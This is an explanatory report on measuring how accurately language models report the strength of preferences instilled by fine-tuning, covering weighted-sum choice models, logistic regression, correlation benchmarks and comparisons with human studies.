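# How precisely language models report the strength of their learned preferences

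## What it means to report the strength of a preference, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. When researchers ask a model to choose between two apartments based on their descriptions, and repeat this with many pairs, its choices form a pattern. For example, it may favor larger apartments and lower rents. Researchers can also ask the model about this pattern and compare its answers with its choices to find out how much it can report about itself.

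A preference has a direction, which is whether a feature counts for or against an option, and a strength, which is how much it counts. A model may correctly report that it favors large apartments and low rents, yet be unable to report whether an extra bedroom would make up for a 10 percent higher rent. When one option is better on nearly every feature, the directions are enough to settle the choice, but otherwise it also depends on the strengths.

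Economists and marketing researchers similarly distinguish between people's stated preferences, taken from surveys, and their revealed preferences, taken from sales. Betancourt (2026) warns in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that the two can disagree. For language models, the comparison is between a model's description of its own preferences and a long series of its choices, and both must be expressed as numbers to measure how closely they match.

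### Fine-tuning and adapters

A model's report of its preferences can look like self-knowledge when it is only common sense. Most people like larger homes, so a model that reports liking them may only be describing what people like. To avoid this problem, experimenters give a model preferences that can't be guessed from common sense, such as a liking for low ceilings, and then ask about them.

Researchers can set the strength of a model's preference by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make that answer more probable. The method can be precise. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open model toward preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices afterwards closely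 matched the targets.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter, which takes a lot of memory and computation when a model has billions of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that trains far fewer parameters. Much of a language model consists of large matrices W, each of which turns an input x into an output Wx. A LoRA adapter keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, which change the output to Wx + BAx. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. The number of trained parameters depends on the rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while its adapter at rank 8 holds about 197,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

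A second advantage of adapters for studying self-report is that they keep what the model learned from the training choices in a separate set of parameters. Researchers can remove these parameters one layer at a time to see whether the choices or the reports change.

### Choice as a weighted sum

Most of the experiments rest on one simple model of choice. Each option has a utility, a single number that sums up everything for and against it, and the chooser takes the option with the higher utility. The utility is a weighted sum of the option's features:

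U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the features, each rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1, and w₁ to w₅ are the attribute weights. A positive weight counts in favor of an option and a negative one against it. The weight's absolute value is its strength.

Suppose a chooser gives a condo's floor area a weight of 100, natural light 60, ceiling height 20, street noise −40 and price −80. Condo A has more floor area than condo B by 0.5 of the possible range, but less light by 0.3 of the range and lower ceilings by 0.4. The two are equal in noise and price. The difference in utility is 100 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.4 = 24, so the chooser takes A. A second chooser's weights have the same signs, but all have a size of 100. The difference is then 50 − 30 − 40 = −20, so the second chooser takes B. The two choosers have the same likes and dislikes and differ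 only in how strong these are, which affects their choices only when a strong attribute favors one option and weaker ones favor the other.

A real decision-maker may not work this way. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) fitted several models to the choices of people picking homes and movies. A graded weighted sum was the best description for only 40 percent of the people. Others used shortcuts, either relying on a single attribute or counting every attribute they cared about equally. People who count attributes equally can report their preferences completely by listing what counts for and against an option, since there are no differences in strength to report.

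The evidence for language models is more favorable to the weighted sum, but still partial. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* checked models' choices against six conditions that economists require before describing choices with a utility. Three held perfectly or nearly so: monotonicity (more of a good thing is better), transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and continuity (no sudden jumps in preference). These results support using a utility, but they don't show that it is a plain sum with no interactions between features. In fine-tuning experiments, the experimenters also know the rule that generated the training choices, so they can check how closely the model learned to follow it.

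### Recovering weights from choices

Measuring how accurately a model reports its preferences involves three sets of weights. Experimenters use target weights to generate the training choices. Learned weights are inferred from the model's own choices after training. Reported weights are those the model outputs when asked, usually as a number from −100 to 100 for each attribute. Reports should be compared with the learned weights, because training may not have fully instilled the target weights. If the learned weights differ from the targets, a model that reports the targets is describing its choices inaccurately.

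Researchers can't read learned weights directly from a model, so they infer them by logistic regression. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Self-Interpretability* on models they had trained on randomly chosen attribute weights.

1. Show the model many new pairs of options and record which it picks.
2. For each pair, compute the difference between A and B on every attribute and divide it by that attribute's range. This gives five numbers, d₁ to d₅, each between −1 and 1.
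3. Assume that the chance of picking A rises smoothly with the weighted sum of those differences: P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅. When z is 0 the chance is 50 percent; at z = 2 it is 88 percent.
4. Search for the values of β₁ to β₅ that make the recorded picks most probable. These are the learned weights.

If a model follows its weighted sum without error, the last step has no finite best answer. Once the β values predict every pick, doubling them makes every pick more probable, so larger values always fit better. Statisticians prevent this by favoring small values. Plunkett and colleagues assumed beforehand that each weight comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, penalized large weights and then rescaled each fitted set so that its largest weight had size 100. In both cases,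 the overall size of the fitted weights depends partly on the statistician's choices.

The two teams also collected different data. Plunkett and colleagues collected 50 picks for each set of five weights, with the model always giving its most probable answer. Atkinson and colleagues used only 16 pairs per set but recorded the probability that the model assigned to "A" and to "B". A pair where the model gives A 98 percent is more informative about its preferences than one where it gives A 52 percent, but a record of picks alone would list both as A. Atkinson and colleagues therefore entered each pair in the regression twice, once as a pick of A and once as a pick of B, and weighted each entry by its probability.

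A model's bias toward one label can distort the fit. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fitted a similar regression and found that every model tested favored either option A or option B, apart from any preference between their contents. Swapping the order of the options on half the trials keeps this bias from being mistaken for a preference between the options themselves.

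### Relative strength and absolute level

Multiplying all five weights by the same positive number doesn't change the chooser's picks. The condo chooser who preferred A by 24 points would still prefer it, by 12 points, if every weight were halved. Strict choices therefore carry no information about the overall scale of the weights.

Even when choices are somewhat inconsistent, they can't reveal the absolute size of the weights. In the logistic formula, halving the weights reduces z from 2 to 1 and the chance of picking A from 88 to 73 percent. Doubling the random error while keeping the original weights has the same effect, so no record of choices can distinguish the two. Bunch (1991) makes the general point in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* that choices reveal only differences in utility, and the scale can't be recovered. Morris and colleagues handled this by restricting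 weights to a range from −1 to 1 and fitting a separate number for how consistently each person followed them.

Choices reveal the relative strength of a preference, meaning the size of one weight compared with the chooser's other weights. Rescaling all the weights together doesn't change their ratios. If floor area has five times the weight of ceiling height, it still does when both weights are halved. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price gives a willingness to pay, a ratio whose natural unit is money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* reports such amounts in Hong Kong dollars.

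Absolute level is how often or how far a model acts in a given way, measured in units fixed in advance, and it needs a different kind of test. The clearest case is a rate of behavior. If a model abandons correct answers under pushback 40 percent of the time and predicts 10 percent, the prediction is wrong by 30 points, and a difference in scale can't explain the error. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) scored predicted rates of this sort. A model could rank its tendencies perfectly while understating all of them, or give a roughly accurate average rate without being able to predict when the behavior is more likely.

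### Five measures of accuracy

Sign agreement is the share of attributes for which the reported and learned weights are both positive or both negative, so it measures only direction. When experimenters pick the directions at random, guessing gets half of them right.

The usual measure of report accuracy is the Pearson correlation, written r, between the reported and learned weights. Some papers call it faithfulness. It measures how well the two sets of weights rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To compute it, researchers subtract each set's mean from its members, multiply the paired differences and add up the products. They then divide this total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Doubling every reported weight, or adding 10 to each, leaves r unchanged, which suits attribute weights because their scale is arbitrary.

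Papers compute the correlation over different sets of weights. Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights from all their choice settings into one correlation. Atkinson and colleagues computed one correlation for each set of five weights and averaged the results. A correlation over five points is noisy, so only the average deserves much trust.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between report and measurement, regardless of whether the report was too high or too low. Signed bias is the average of report minus measurement, so overstatements and understatements cancel, and the result shows whether reports tend to be too high or too low. Both measures suit rates, where a negative bias means that the model understates how often it acts in some way. They need care with attribute weights, because their values depend on how researchers rescale the learned weights. Morris and colleagues could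 report an average error alongside r because their fitted and reported weights both ran from −1 to 1.

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect report could reach when the measured behavior is uncertain. A rate measured from eight trials will differ somewhat from the true rate, so a model that reported the true rate would seem to be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of repeat measurements from each observed rate and its number of trials, and the correlation between the two members of each pair is the reliability. Since each repeat contains its own error, a measurement correlates better with the truth than with another noisy measurement, and the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. If reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a report with r = 0.4 has reached half of the possible correlation. Blandfort and Pawar discarded cases with a reliability below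 0.5. Learned weights also have a ceiling, because they are estimated from a limited number of choices. Morris and colleagues gave each person 100 choices after simulations showed that estimating nine weights took about that many.

### A worked example

In the condo chooser example, a regression might recover the learned weights (100, 60, 20, −40, −80). Four possible reports show how the measures can give different results.

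| Report | Reported weights | Correct signs | r | Mean absolute error | r between absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 100, 100, 100, −100, −100 | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 40 | undefined |
| Every weight halved | 50, 30, 10, −20, −40 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Sizes in reverse order | 20, 60, 100, −80, −40 | 5 of 5 | 0.62 | 48 | −1.00 |
| One wrong sign | 100, 60, −20, −40, −80 | 4 of 5 | 0.97 | 8 | 1.00 |

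The first report gets the direction of every preference right but gives no information about strength. The learned weights have a mean of 12 and the reported weights a mean of 20. The products of their deviations from these means add up to 28,800, and the squared deviations add up to 21,280 for the learned weights and 48,000 for the reported ones. Dividing 28,800 by the square root of the product of those two sums gives a correlation of 0.90. A chooser who followed this report would pick the wrong condo in the choice between A and B, even though most fields would treat a correlation of 0.90 as near-perfect knowledge.

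Reporting every weight at half its size gives a perfect correlation and an average error of 30. For attribute weights this error is harmless, since the halved weights lead to the same choices. If the numbers were rates of behavior, an error of 30 points would be a serious failure. The signed bias is only −6 because the errors on positive and negative weights nearly cancel. The bias calculated from absolute sizes is −30, which describes the report much better because every weight is understated.

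The third report is the most troubling. It ranks the strengths exactly backwards, with ceiling height as the most important attribute and floor area as the least, but it still scores 0.62, entirely because of the signs.

### What correct signs alone can score

The score from one set of five weights could be a fluke, so it helps to know how a signs-only report scores in general. The calculation here is original to this report and uses only the definitions above.

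Suppose experimenters draw the weights evenly from −100 to 100, as Plunkett and colleagues did for their target weights, and the learned weights keep the same spread. Suppose also that the model reports 100 for every positive weight and −100 for every negative one. Over many weights, the reports and the learned weights both average zero, so r is the average product of report and weight, divided by the product of their standard deviations.

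- Multiplying a weight by a report with the same sign gives 100 times the size of the weight. Sizes run evenly from 0 to 100 and average 50, so the average product is 100 × 50.
- The standard deviation of the reports is 100.
- The standard deviation of the weights is 100/√3, or about 57.7.

The hundreds cancel, so r = 50/57.7, or about 0.87. Squaring r gives 0.75, so the signs account for three quarters of the variance in the weights without any information about strength.

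Real reports get some directions wrong. Let p be the share of signs that are right, and suppose for now that mistakes are as common on strong weights as on weak ones. Each correct sign adds to the average product and each wrong one subtracts the same amount on average, so

r ≈ 0.87 × (2p − 1)

With 90 percent of the signs right, r is about 0.69. With 80 percent right it is 0.52, and with half right it is zero. A model whose reports carry no information about strength would therefore score a correlation of 0.5 if it got 79 percent of the signs right.

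Mistakes are probably more common on weak weights, whose direction makes little difference to any choice, and this raises the score. Suppose 80 percent of the signs are right and all the mistakes fall on the weakest fifth of the weights. The correctly signed weights then have an average size of 60, and the wrongly signed ones an average size of 10. The average product is 100 × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 10), so r is 46/57.7, or about 0.80, compared with 0.52 when mistakes are equally likely on weights of any size.

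The benchmark also depends on the distribution of the weights. If the distribution is symmetric around zero, a perfect signs-only report scores the average size of the weights divided by their standard deviation. This is 0.80 for weights that follow a bell curve. Under the rescaling that Atkinson and colleagues used, in which the largest of every five target weights has size 100, the pooled figure is about 0.88. It would be 1 if all weights had the same size, because they would then differ only in sign.

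A high correlation alone does not show that a model knows the strength of its preferences. If the weights are evenly spread and the sample is large, a correlation clearly above 0.87 would show it, because a report based only on signs cannot score that high. A lower correlation has at least two possible explanations: the model may know only the directions of its preferences, or it may know both directions and strengths but report them with a good deal of noise.

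### Tests that isolate strength

Two better tests remove the effect of sign. The first computes the correlation separately within the positive weights and within the negative weights. A signs-only report is constant within each group, so its correlation is undefined, while the report with reversed sizes scores −1 in both. This test should cover only attributes whose direction the model got right, because sign errors can otherwise affect the result. In the case above, with every mistake on the weakest fifth, the signs-only report would reach about 0.69 within the positive weights simply because the weak ones carry the wrong sign. The second test correlates the absolute sizes of the reported and actual weights. It avoids this problem and can use every attribute.

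Both tests need many weights. A set of five has only two or three of each sign, too few for a correlation, so researchers would have to pool across sets. Both tests are also harder to pass than the ordinary correlation, regardless of how well the model knows itself, because weights of one sign vary half as much as weights of both signs, and the same measurement error therefore lowers the correlation more. If the regression misses each learned weight by about 20 points, even a perfect report can reach only about 0.82 within the positive weights, compared with 0.94 overall, so each test needs its own noise ceiling.

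Morris and colleagues asked people for the size and direction of each weight in separate questions. They worried that people might score well merely by knowing which attributes they ignore. When they removed the attributes that people reported as nearly irrelevant, the average correlation in their first study was still 0.75. But the remaining weights kept their signs, so correct reports of direction could still have accounted for part of that correlation.

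*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares each hotel attribute's share of mentions in a model's stated reasons with its share of influence on the model's actual recommendations. The rank correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. Because neither share can be negative, these correlations could not have come from models merely reporting the correct direction of their preferences. However, mention counts are a cruder measure than stated weights, and a model might mention the attributes that matter to most travelers without drawing on any information about its own preferences.

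## Models trained on randomly chosen attribute weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested self-report in two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They gave the models randomly chosen preferences, then asked them to report those preferences as numbers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which discusses several tests of self-knowledge in language models, calls this "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". The controls are good, but it is less clear whether the reports contain any information about the strength of the preferences.

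The experiment used 100 characters, each choosing among options for one kind of product or service, such as condos, refrigerators or vacations. Each character's options differed on five numerical attributes. Plunkett and colleagues drew a random target weight for each of the 500 attributes, with every value from −100 to 100 equally likely.

The characters kept the 100 sets of preferences separate. They also avoided the problem that companies often train their models to deny having preferences. Using characters meant that the models reported how they chose for someone else, but the team later ran similar experiments in which the models chose for themselves, and found similar results.

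### One character, from training choice to reported number

One character is Jason Bourne, the fictional spy, who is choosing a central vacuum system. The two options below come from the published prompt, but the attribute ranges and target weights are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Width of range | A minus B, as a share of the range | Target weight | Contribution |
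|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 700 | −0.47 | 20 | −9.4 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 30 | 0.10 | 70 | 7.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.25 | −40 | −10.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 35 | 0.40 | 90 | 36.0 |
| Filtration efficiency (percent) | 97 | 95 | 10 | 0.20 | −60 | −12.0 |

The contributions add up to 11.6, so the correct answer for this pair is A. These preferences are strange, because this Bourne likes a loud machine and dislikes good filtration. If every weight kept its sign but had a size of 100, the total would be −42 and the answer would be B, so a model that learned only the signs of the weights would get this pair wrong.

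Each training example describes a pair of options and ends with a single letter, A or B. There are 50 examples for each character, 5,000 in all, and one model is trained on the whole set. OpenAI's fine-tuning service ran through the set three times with default settings. The training text never states the weights, so the model has to learn the five weights for a character such as Bourne from 50 answers of A or B.

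After training, Plunkett and colleagues had the model choose between the vacuum systems in 50 new pairs and used logistic regression to infer its learned weights from those choices. Then, in a new conversation, they again mentioned Bourne and listed two vacuum systems, but asked the model to estimate how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told it to answer with only five numbers and averaged its answers over ten prompts.

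For hose reach, the regression might give a learned weight of 1.9 on its own arbitrary scale, and the averaged report might be 65. These two numbers make one point on a scatter plot. Each model has 500 points, and its report accuracy is the correlation between learned weights and averaged reports across them.

### Results

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
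| Reported weights with learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports of the model before fine-tuning with learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Both models learned to choose roughly as intended, and both reported their weights far better than chance. With 500 attributes, each report accuracy has a margin of error of about ±0.07, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.50 could easily be noise.

Correlations of this size are moderate. Squaring them gives the share of variance in the learned weights that the reports account for, which is 29 percent for GPT-4o and 25 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Based on a rough geometric estimate, someone using GPT-4o's reported weights to predict its picks would be right on about two pairs in three, compared with one in two for a coin flip.

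Error in the regression's estimates of the learned weights could make the reports look less accurate than they are, but only to a limited extent. For GPT-4o, the estimated weights correlate with the targets at 0.84, and both measurement error and incomplete training lower that correlation. If measurement error were the only cause, the noise ceiling for reports would be 0.84, and GPT-4o's corrected report accuracy would be 0.54/0.84, or 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. These corrected figures are upper limits, since incomplete training probably causes some of the shortfall in the correlation between estimated and target weights.

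### What the controls rule out

Random weights prevent the models from succeeding by common sense, since no one can guess that Jason Bourne wants a loud vacuum cleaner. The same fine-tuned models also chose for 100 new characters, whose preferences they had to make up, and their reports matched those choices at 0.46 and 0.40. These scores are nearly as high as the ones for trained preferences, but they are much weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports.

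Random targets don't fully solve the problem, because reports are compared with the learned weights, which differ somewhat from the targets. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that the differences partly reflect the models' earlier common-sense leanings. A model trained to dislike large condos, for example, may end up disliking them less than its target specifies. A report based only on common sense could then partly match the learned weights without any knowledge of what the training instilled.

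This effect could be surprisingly large. If a report is unrelated to the targets, its highest possible correlation with the learned weights is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between learned and target weights. This limit is 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, almost exactly the models' actual scores. Reports could reach these limits only if every deviation from the targets came from common sense, which is very unlikely, but the random draw alone does not rule it out.

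Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same general knowledge about condos and vacuum cleaners but had not seen the training choices. Their reports correlated with the weights the fine-tuned models learned at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains little of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

This control still has the weakness that models may misread the scale. The prompt asks "how heavily" the model weighted an attribute, so a model that dislikes noise might answer 80 to mean that noise matters a lot, when it should answer −80. If the original models made this mistake more often than the fine-tuned ones, their low scores would understate what common sense can do. Results from Qwen3, a family of open models, make this less worrying. Atkinson and colleagues gave these models nearly the same prompt and found that all but the smallest reported their native preferences better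 than chance without fine-tuning.

Asking for reports in a separate conversation also prevents a model from estimating its weights from its earlier choices, as an outside observer could. Morris and colleagues showed volunteers all 100 choices that another person had made and paid them for working out that person's weights. The volunteers' estimates had an average correlation with those weights of about 0.63 for choices between homes and 0.32 for choices between films. The figure for homes is higher than either model's report accuracy, so a score of 0.54 from a model that could see its earlier choices would be weak evidence that it can report its weights without inferring them from those choices.

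A model could learn very little about its five weights by silently working out which option it would pick from the one pair in the report prompt. That gives it only a single pick, and it can't combine picks across the ten prompts because each is a separate conversation.

The information in the reports must therefore come from the fine-tuning. The controls can't show whether the reports draw on the same weights that guide the models' choices, or on a separate description of the character's tastes that the models also learned in training.

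### Direction or strength

Under the signs-only formula, a model with no information about strength would need 81 percent of the signs right to score 0.54 and 79 percent to score 0.50. In the extreme case, where every mistake is on a weaker weight than every correct answer, 57 percent would be enough for 0.54 and 54 percent for 0.50. Information about direction alone could therefore explain both models' scores.

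A model that reported its true weights with a large random error could get the same score, so this result does not show that the models lacked knowledge of strength. The error would need a standard deviation of about 90 points on the 200-point scale to bring the correlation down to 0.54. A model with that much error would get about 70 percent of the signs right.

Analyzing positive and negative weights separately would help to tell the two possibilities apart, but Plunkett and colleagues did not publish such an analysis. Their scatter plots show one point per attribute, and their statistical appendix describes a single regression over positive and negative weights together. Atkinson and colleagues don't separate the signs either. Plunkett and colleagues have made their 100 sets of characters and attributes public, so another team could easily repeat the experiment and correlate the sizes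 of the learned and reported weights within each sign.

Researchers should look at individual answers as well as averages, because averaging ten reports can create differences in size that no single report contains. A model that only answers 80 or −80 would average 64 if it gave the positive answer nine times out of ten, and 0 if it gave each answer equally often. A model probably reports the direction of its strong preferences more consistently than that of its weak ones. Its averages would then be farther from zero for stronger preferences, even though each answer conveyed only a direction. Researchers could still use this pattern, but a user who asked the question once would learn nothing about strength.

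The correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between learned and target weights don't show whether training instilled the strengths of the preferences as well as their directions. A model that learned every direction correctly but gave all the attributes equal weight would also score 0.87. A model with properly graded weights might score the same, because measurement error from 50 picks would lower its correlation.

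If the models learned preferences of roughly equal strength, a list of likes and dislikes would describe those preferences almost completely. Researchers would need to compare the sizes of the learned and target weights before treating the omission of strength as a fault in the reports.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that models can give "accurate, quantitative descriptions" of the processes behind their decisions. The models' numerical reports are more accurate than chance, but the published correlations are low enough that the numbers could reflect only whether a model likes or dislikes an attribute, not how strongly.

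### Comparison with people

Plunkett and colleagues compare their models with the people Morris and colleagues studied, and give a correlation of about 0.80 as the best human result. That was the average in the first study of choices between homes, but a second study, which generated new pairs of homes for each participant, averaged 0.86. A study of choices between films averaged 0.57.

The models' correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 seem low compared with people's results for homes and similar to their results for films. However, the two teams calculated their correlations differently. Morris and colleagues computed one for each person over nine attributes and averaged across people, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 500 attributes. Morris and colleagues also fitted a regression to everyone's weights at once, and its standardized coefficient is closer to the models' correlations.

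About half of the people in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute and could score a perfect correlation by naming it. The models' random targets almost always gave substantial weight to several attributes, so it is fairer to compare the models with people who used more than one.

| Study by Morris and colleagues | Average correlation per person | Same, without single-attribute choosers | Pooled coefficient | Same, without single-attribute choosers |
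|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The human figures in the last column range from 0.43 to 0.58, and both models fall within that range. The comparison is only approximate because the regression allows a separate baseline and slope for each person and each attribute, while a plain correlation does not. Still, most of the apparent human advantage disappears when humans and models are compared using more similar calculations and types of chooser.

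The tasks also differed in ways that helped the people. They had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, and the instructions had told them to pay attention to how they chose. The models reported in a fresh conversation. People also had ordinary tastes, and reporting a preference for a better kitchen or less traffic takes little self-knowledge, whereas about half of the models' preferences went against common sense. Each person had nine weights to report, while each model had 500 across 100 characters.

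The scoring method also helped people somewhat. Participants reported their weights in three formats: a graded scale, a list of the attributes they had cared about, and the single most important attribute. Morris and colleagues combined the three answers based on which decision method best fitted each person's choices, so they scored someone who seemed to rely on one attribute mainly on the single-attribute answer. Other ways of combining the answers gave similar results, so this probably made little difference.

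The models also had advantages over people. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports from each model, which removes some random error, and trained the models on choices that followed a weighted sum exactly. People may change their approach partway through a long series of choices, or use rules that a weighted sum describes badly. Either would make their weights harder to measure, which would lower their scores.

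With so many differences, the comparison can't show whether people or these models know their preferences better, but it does give a sense of what counts as a good score. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for people choosing homes, and the mean prediction was 0.44. Both models scored above 0.44 on preferences they could not have guessed.

### Evidence from later models

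Giving people and language models the same task allows a more direct comparison. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) described such a task for people in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, and *Worth the Weight* used it with 436 people and with language models. Participants chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then reported in two formats how much weight they had placed on each attribute.

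GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. Three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did as well as people or better. *Worth the Weight* concludes that accurate knowledge of decision weights is a recent ability in language models.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The models used their native preferences about homes, so their accuracy could again come from common sense. A newer model might do better because its choices follow common sense more consistently, without knowing any more about itself. The result does suggest that GPT-4o's moderate scores may not be typical of later models, including those that have since replaced all three.

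Testing this properly requires random weights. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the random-weight part of the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Only the largest models learned to report their new preferences accurately with ordinary training.

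## How reports change as a preference is learned

Plunkett and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for reports only after training, so their results can't show whether reports improved together with choices or only later. Atkinson and colleagues measured both throughout training in open models, which they could save and test at any step.

### Accurate choices come first

Atkinson and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, to choose on behalf of the same 100 characters. During training, they tracked report accuracy and choice performance (the correlation between learned and target weights) for a sample of 32 characters.

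Before fine-tuning, the larger models reported their native preferences more accurately than the smaller ones. This accuracy disappeared as the models learned the random preferences. All five models reached a choice performance of about 0.9, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to regain accuracy in its reports.

The initial drop doesn't have to mean that the models lost self-knowledge, since they may have relied on common sense for both their original choices and their original reports. If training makes a model choose noisy hotels for one character while it still reports a liking for quiet, its reports become less accurate because its choices have changed. The later recovery is more informative because it concerns random weights, which common sense can't predict.

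The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended with clearly negative report accuracy. Reports unrelated to the learned weights would have an average accuracy of about zero over many characters, so these reports did contain information about the weights. Reversing the sign of every reported number would have made them better than chance. Common sense doesn't explain the negative accuracy, because random targets agree with it about as often as they contradict it. Atkinson and colleagues leave the result unexplained, but they speculate that training can store a preference in two forms, that only one form leads to accurate reports, and that the smaller models develop only the other.

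The experiment gives only limited support for the idea that accurate reports require a large model. The team trained all five models with the same settings, which may have suited the largest one best. The 14-billion-parameter model also reported its preferences much better when the team trained only its early layers.

### From step 1,000 to step 3,000

The delay is clearest in a separate run of the 32-billion-parameter model with adjusted training settings, which Atkinson and colleagues evaluated on all 100 characters.

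| Training step | Choice performance | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Each step used 32 examples, so the model had seen an average of 320 choices per character by step 1,000 and 960 by step 3,000. GPT-4o saw only 50 choices per character, three times each, and its report accuracy was 0.54. The two teams calculated their correlations differently, but the number of examples doesn't alone determine when reports become accurate.

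The model's choices were still improving considerably after step 1,000, even though the correlation in the table rose only slightly. A small rise in a correlation that is already high can reflect a large reduction in error, and here the share of variance in the learned weights that the targets did not account for fell from 33 percent to 15 percent. Accurate reports may depend on that late improvement. Even so, reports did not improve in step with choices, because most of the gain in choice performance came before step 1,000 and most of the gain in report accuracy came after it.

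The team tried 15 random combinations of training settings and kept the run with the highest average of choice performance and report accuracy at step 2,000, so this run is not typical. Its final score shows that training on choices alone can produce accurate reports, but not how often it does.

A report that gave only the sign of each weight could also reach a report accuracy of 0.83, since such a report can score about 0.88 under the rescaling used in this experiment. To reach 0.83, it would need to get about 97 percent of the signs right if mistakes were equally likely on all weights, or about 84 percent if they all fell on the weakest ones. The sharp rise could therefore mean that the model became able to report which way each character leaned, but not how strongly. Differences in size between the reported weights would not rule this out, since each is an average of 24 reports.

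The choices probably reflected differences in strength by step 3,000, because choice performance reached 0.92, above the roughly 0.88 expected from directions alone. Correlating the absolute sizes of the reported and learned weights at each saved step would show whether the reports also reflected these differences.

The average may also hide differences between characters, as report accuracy varied considerably among them at step 1,000. Perhaps the model could already report some characters' preferences well, and the average rose as it became able to report more of them. However, each character has only five weights, and correlations between two unrelated sets of five numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Scores would vary widely even if the model knew every character equally well, so the spread does not show whether each character's report improved gradually or suddenly.

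### Runs without the delay

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Google's Gemma-4, with 15 combinations of training settings. Some runs of the larger, 31-billion-parameter model reached at least 0.9 on choices and 0.8 on reports. In all other runs with strong choice performance, report accuracy was 0.3 or lower.

In the Gemma-4 runs, reports either improved alongside choices or stayed inaccurate throughout, whereas in the Qwen3 run they improved long after choices did. Reports therefore do not always lag far behind choices. The Gemma-4 results also show that the same model can learn to choose well under different training settings but report its preferences with very different accuracy.

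Atkinson and colleagues also tested reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate thoughts before answering. They took 19 saved versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all trained without reasoning, and turned reasoning on only for the evaluation. Report accuracy stayed fairly high throughout, with no early collapse.

One explanation is that the preferences were available early but the model needed intermediate steps to express them. For example, it could imagine several of a character's choices and estimate the weights from them. Alternatively, reasoning may have made the model rely more on common sense early in training, both when choosing and when reporting, so that its reports would match its choices without any knowledge of the trained preferences. By the end of training, the reports also matched the random targets well, which common sense can't explain. This was a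 single run, so it gives little indication of how reliable the pattern is.

### Why good choices do not guarantee good reports

Training on choices adjusts a model only to make the correct letter more probable. Many internal arrangements can produce the correct letters, and some may have no effect on the numbers the model gives when asked about its weights. The prompts for the two tasks also begin with different labels, so a model could learn to use a character's preferences after only one of the labels. The training data contain no reports that would correct this, so any accurate reports are a side effect of learning to make the choices.

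Atkinson and colleagues showed directly that models can make equally good choices but give very different reports. They briefly trained the versions of the Qwen3 model from steps 1,000 and 3,000 on one new character, using identical data and settings for both. They repeated this with other characters and kept 32 pairs in which both versions had a choice performance of at least 0.9. In every pair, report accuracy was below 0.3 for the model built on the earlier version and above 0.9 for the one built on the later version.

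The team selected pairs with this contrast, so the result does not show how common the contrast is. But the later version had gained more than knowledge of the original 100 characters, since it could learn a new character's preferences in only 24 training steps and then report them accurately. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that longer training moves preference information into earlier layers, where the mechanisms the model already has for putting information into words can use it.

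Testing a model at only one point in training can therefore be misleading. At step 1,000, the 32-billion-parameter model seems almost unable to report what it has learned, but at step 3,000 it seems very good at doing so. GPT-4o's score of 0.54 also comes from a single point, so longer training might have produced a much higher score or a lower one.

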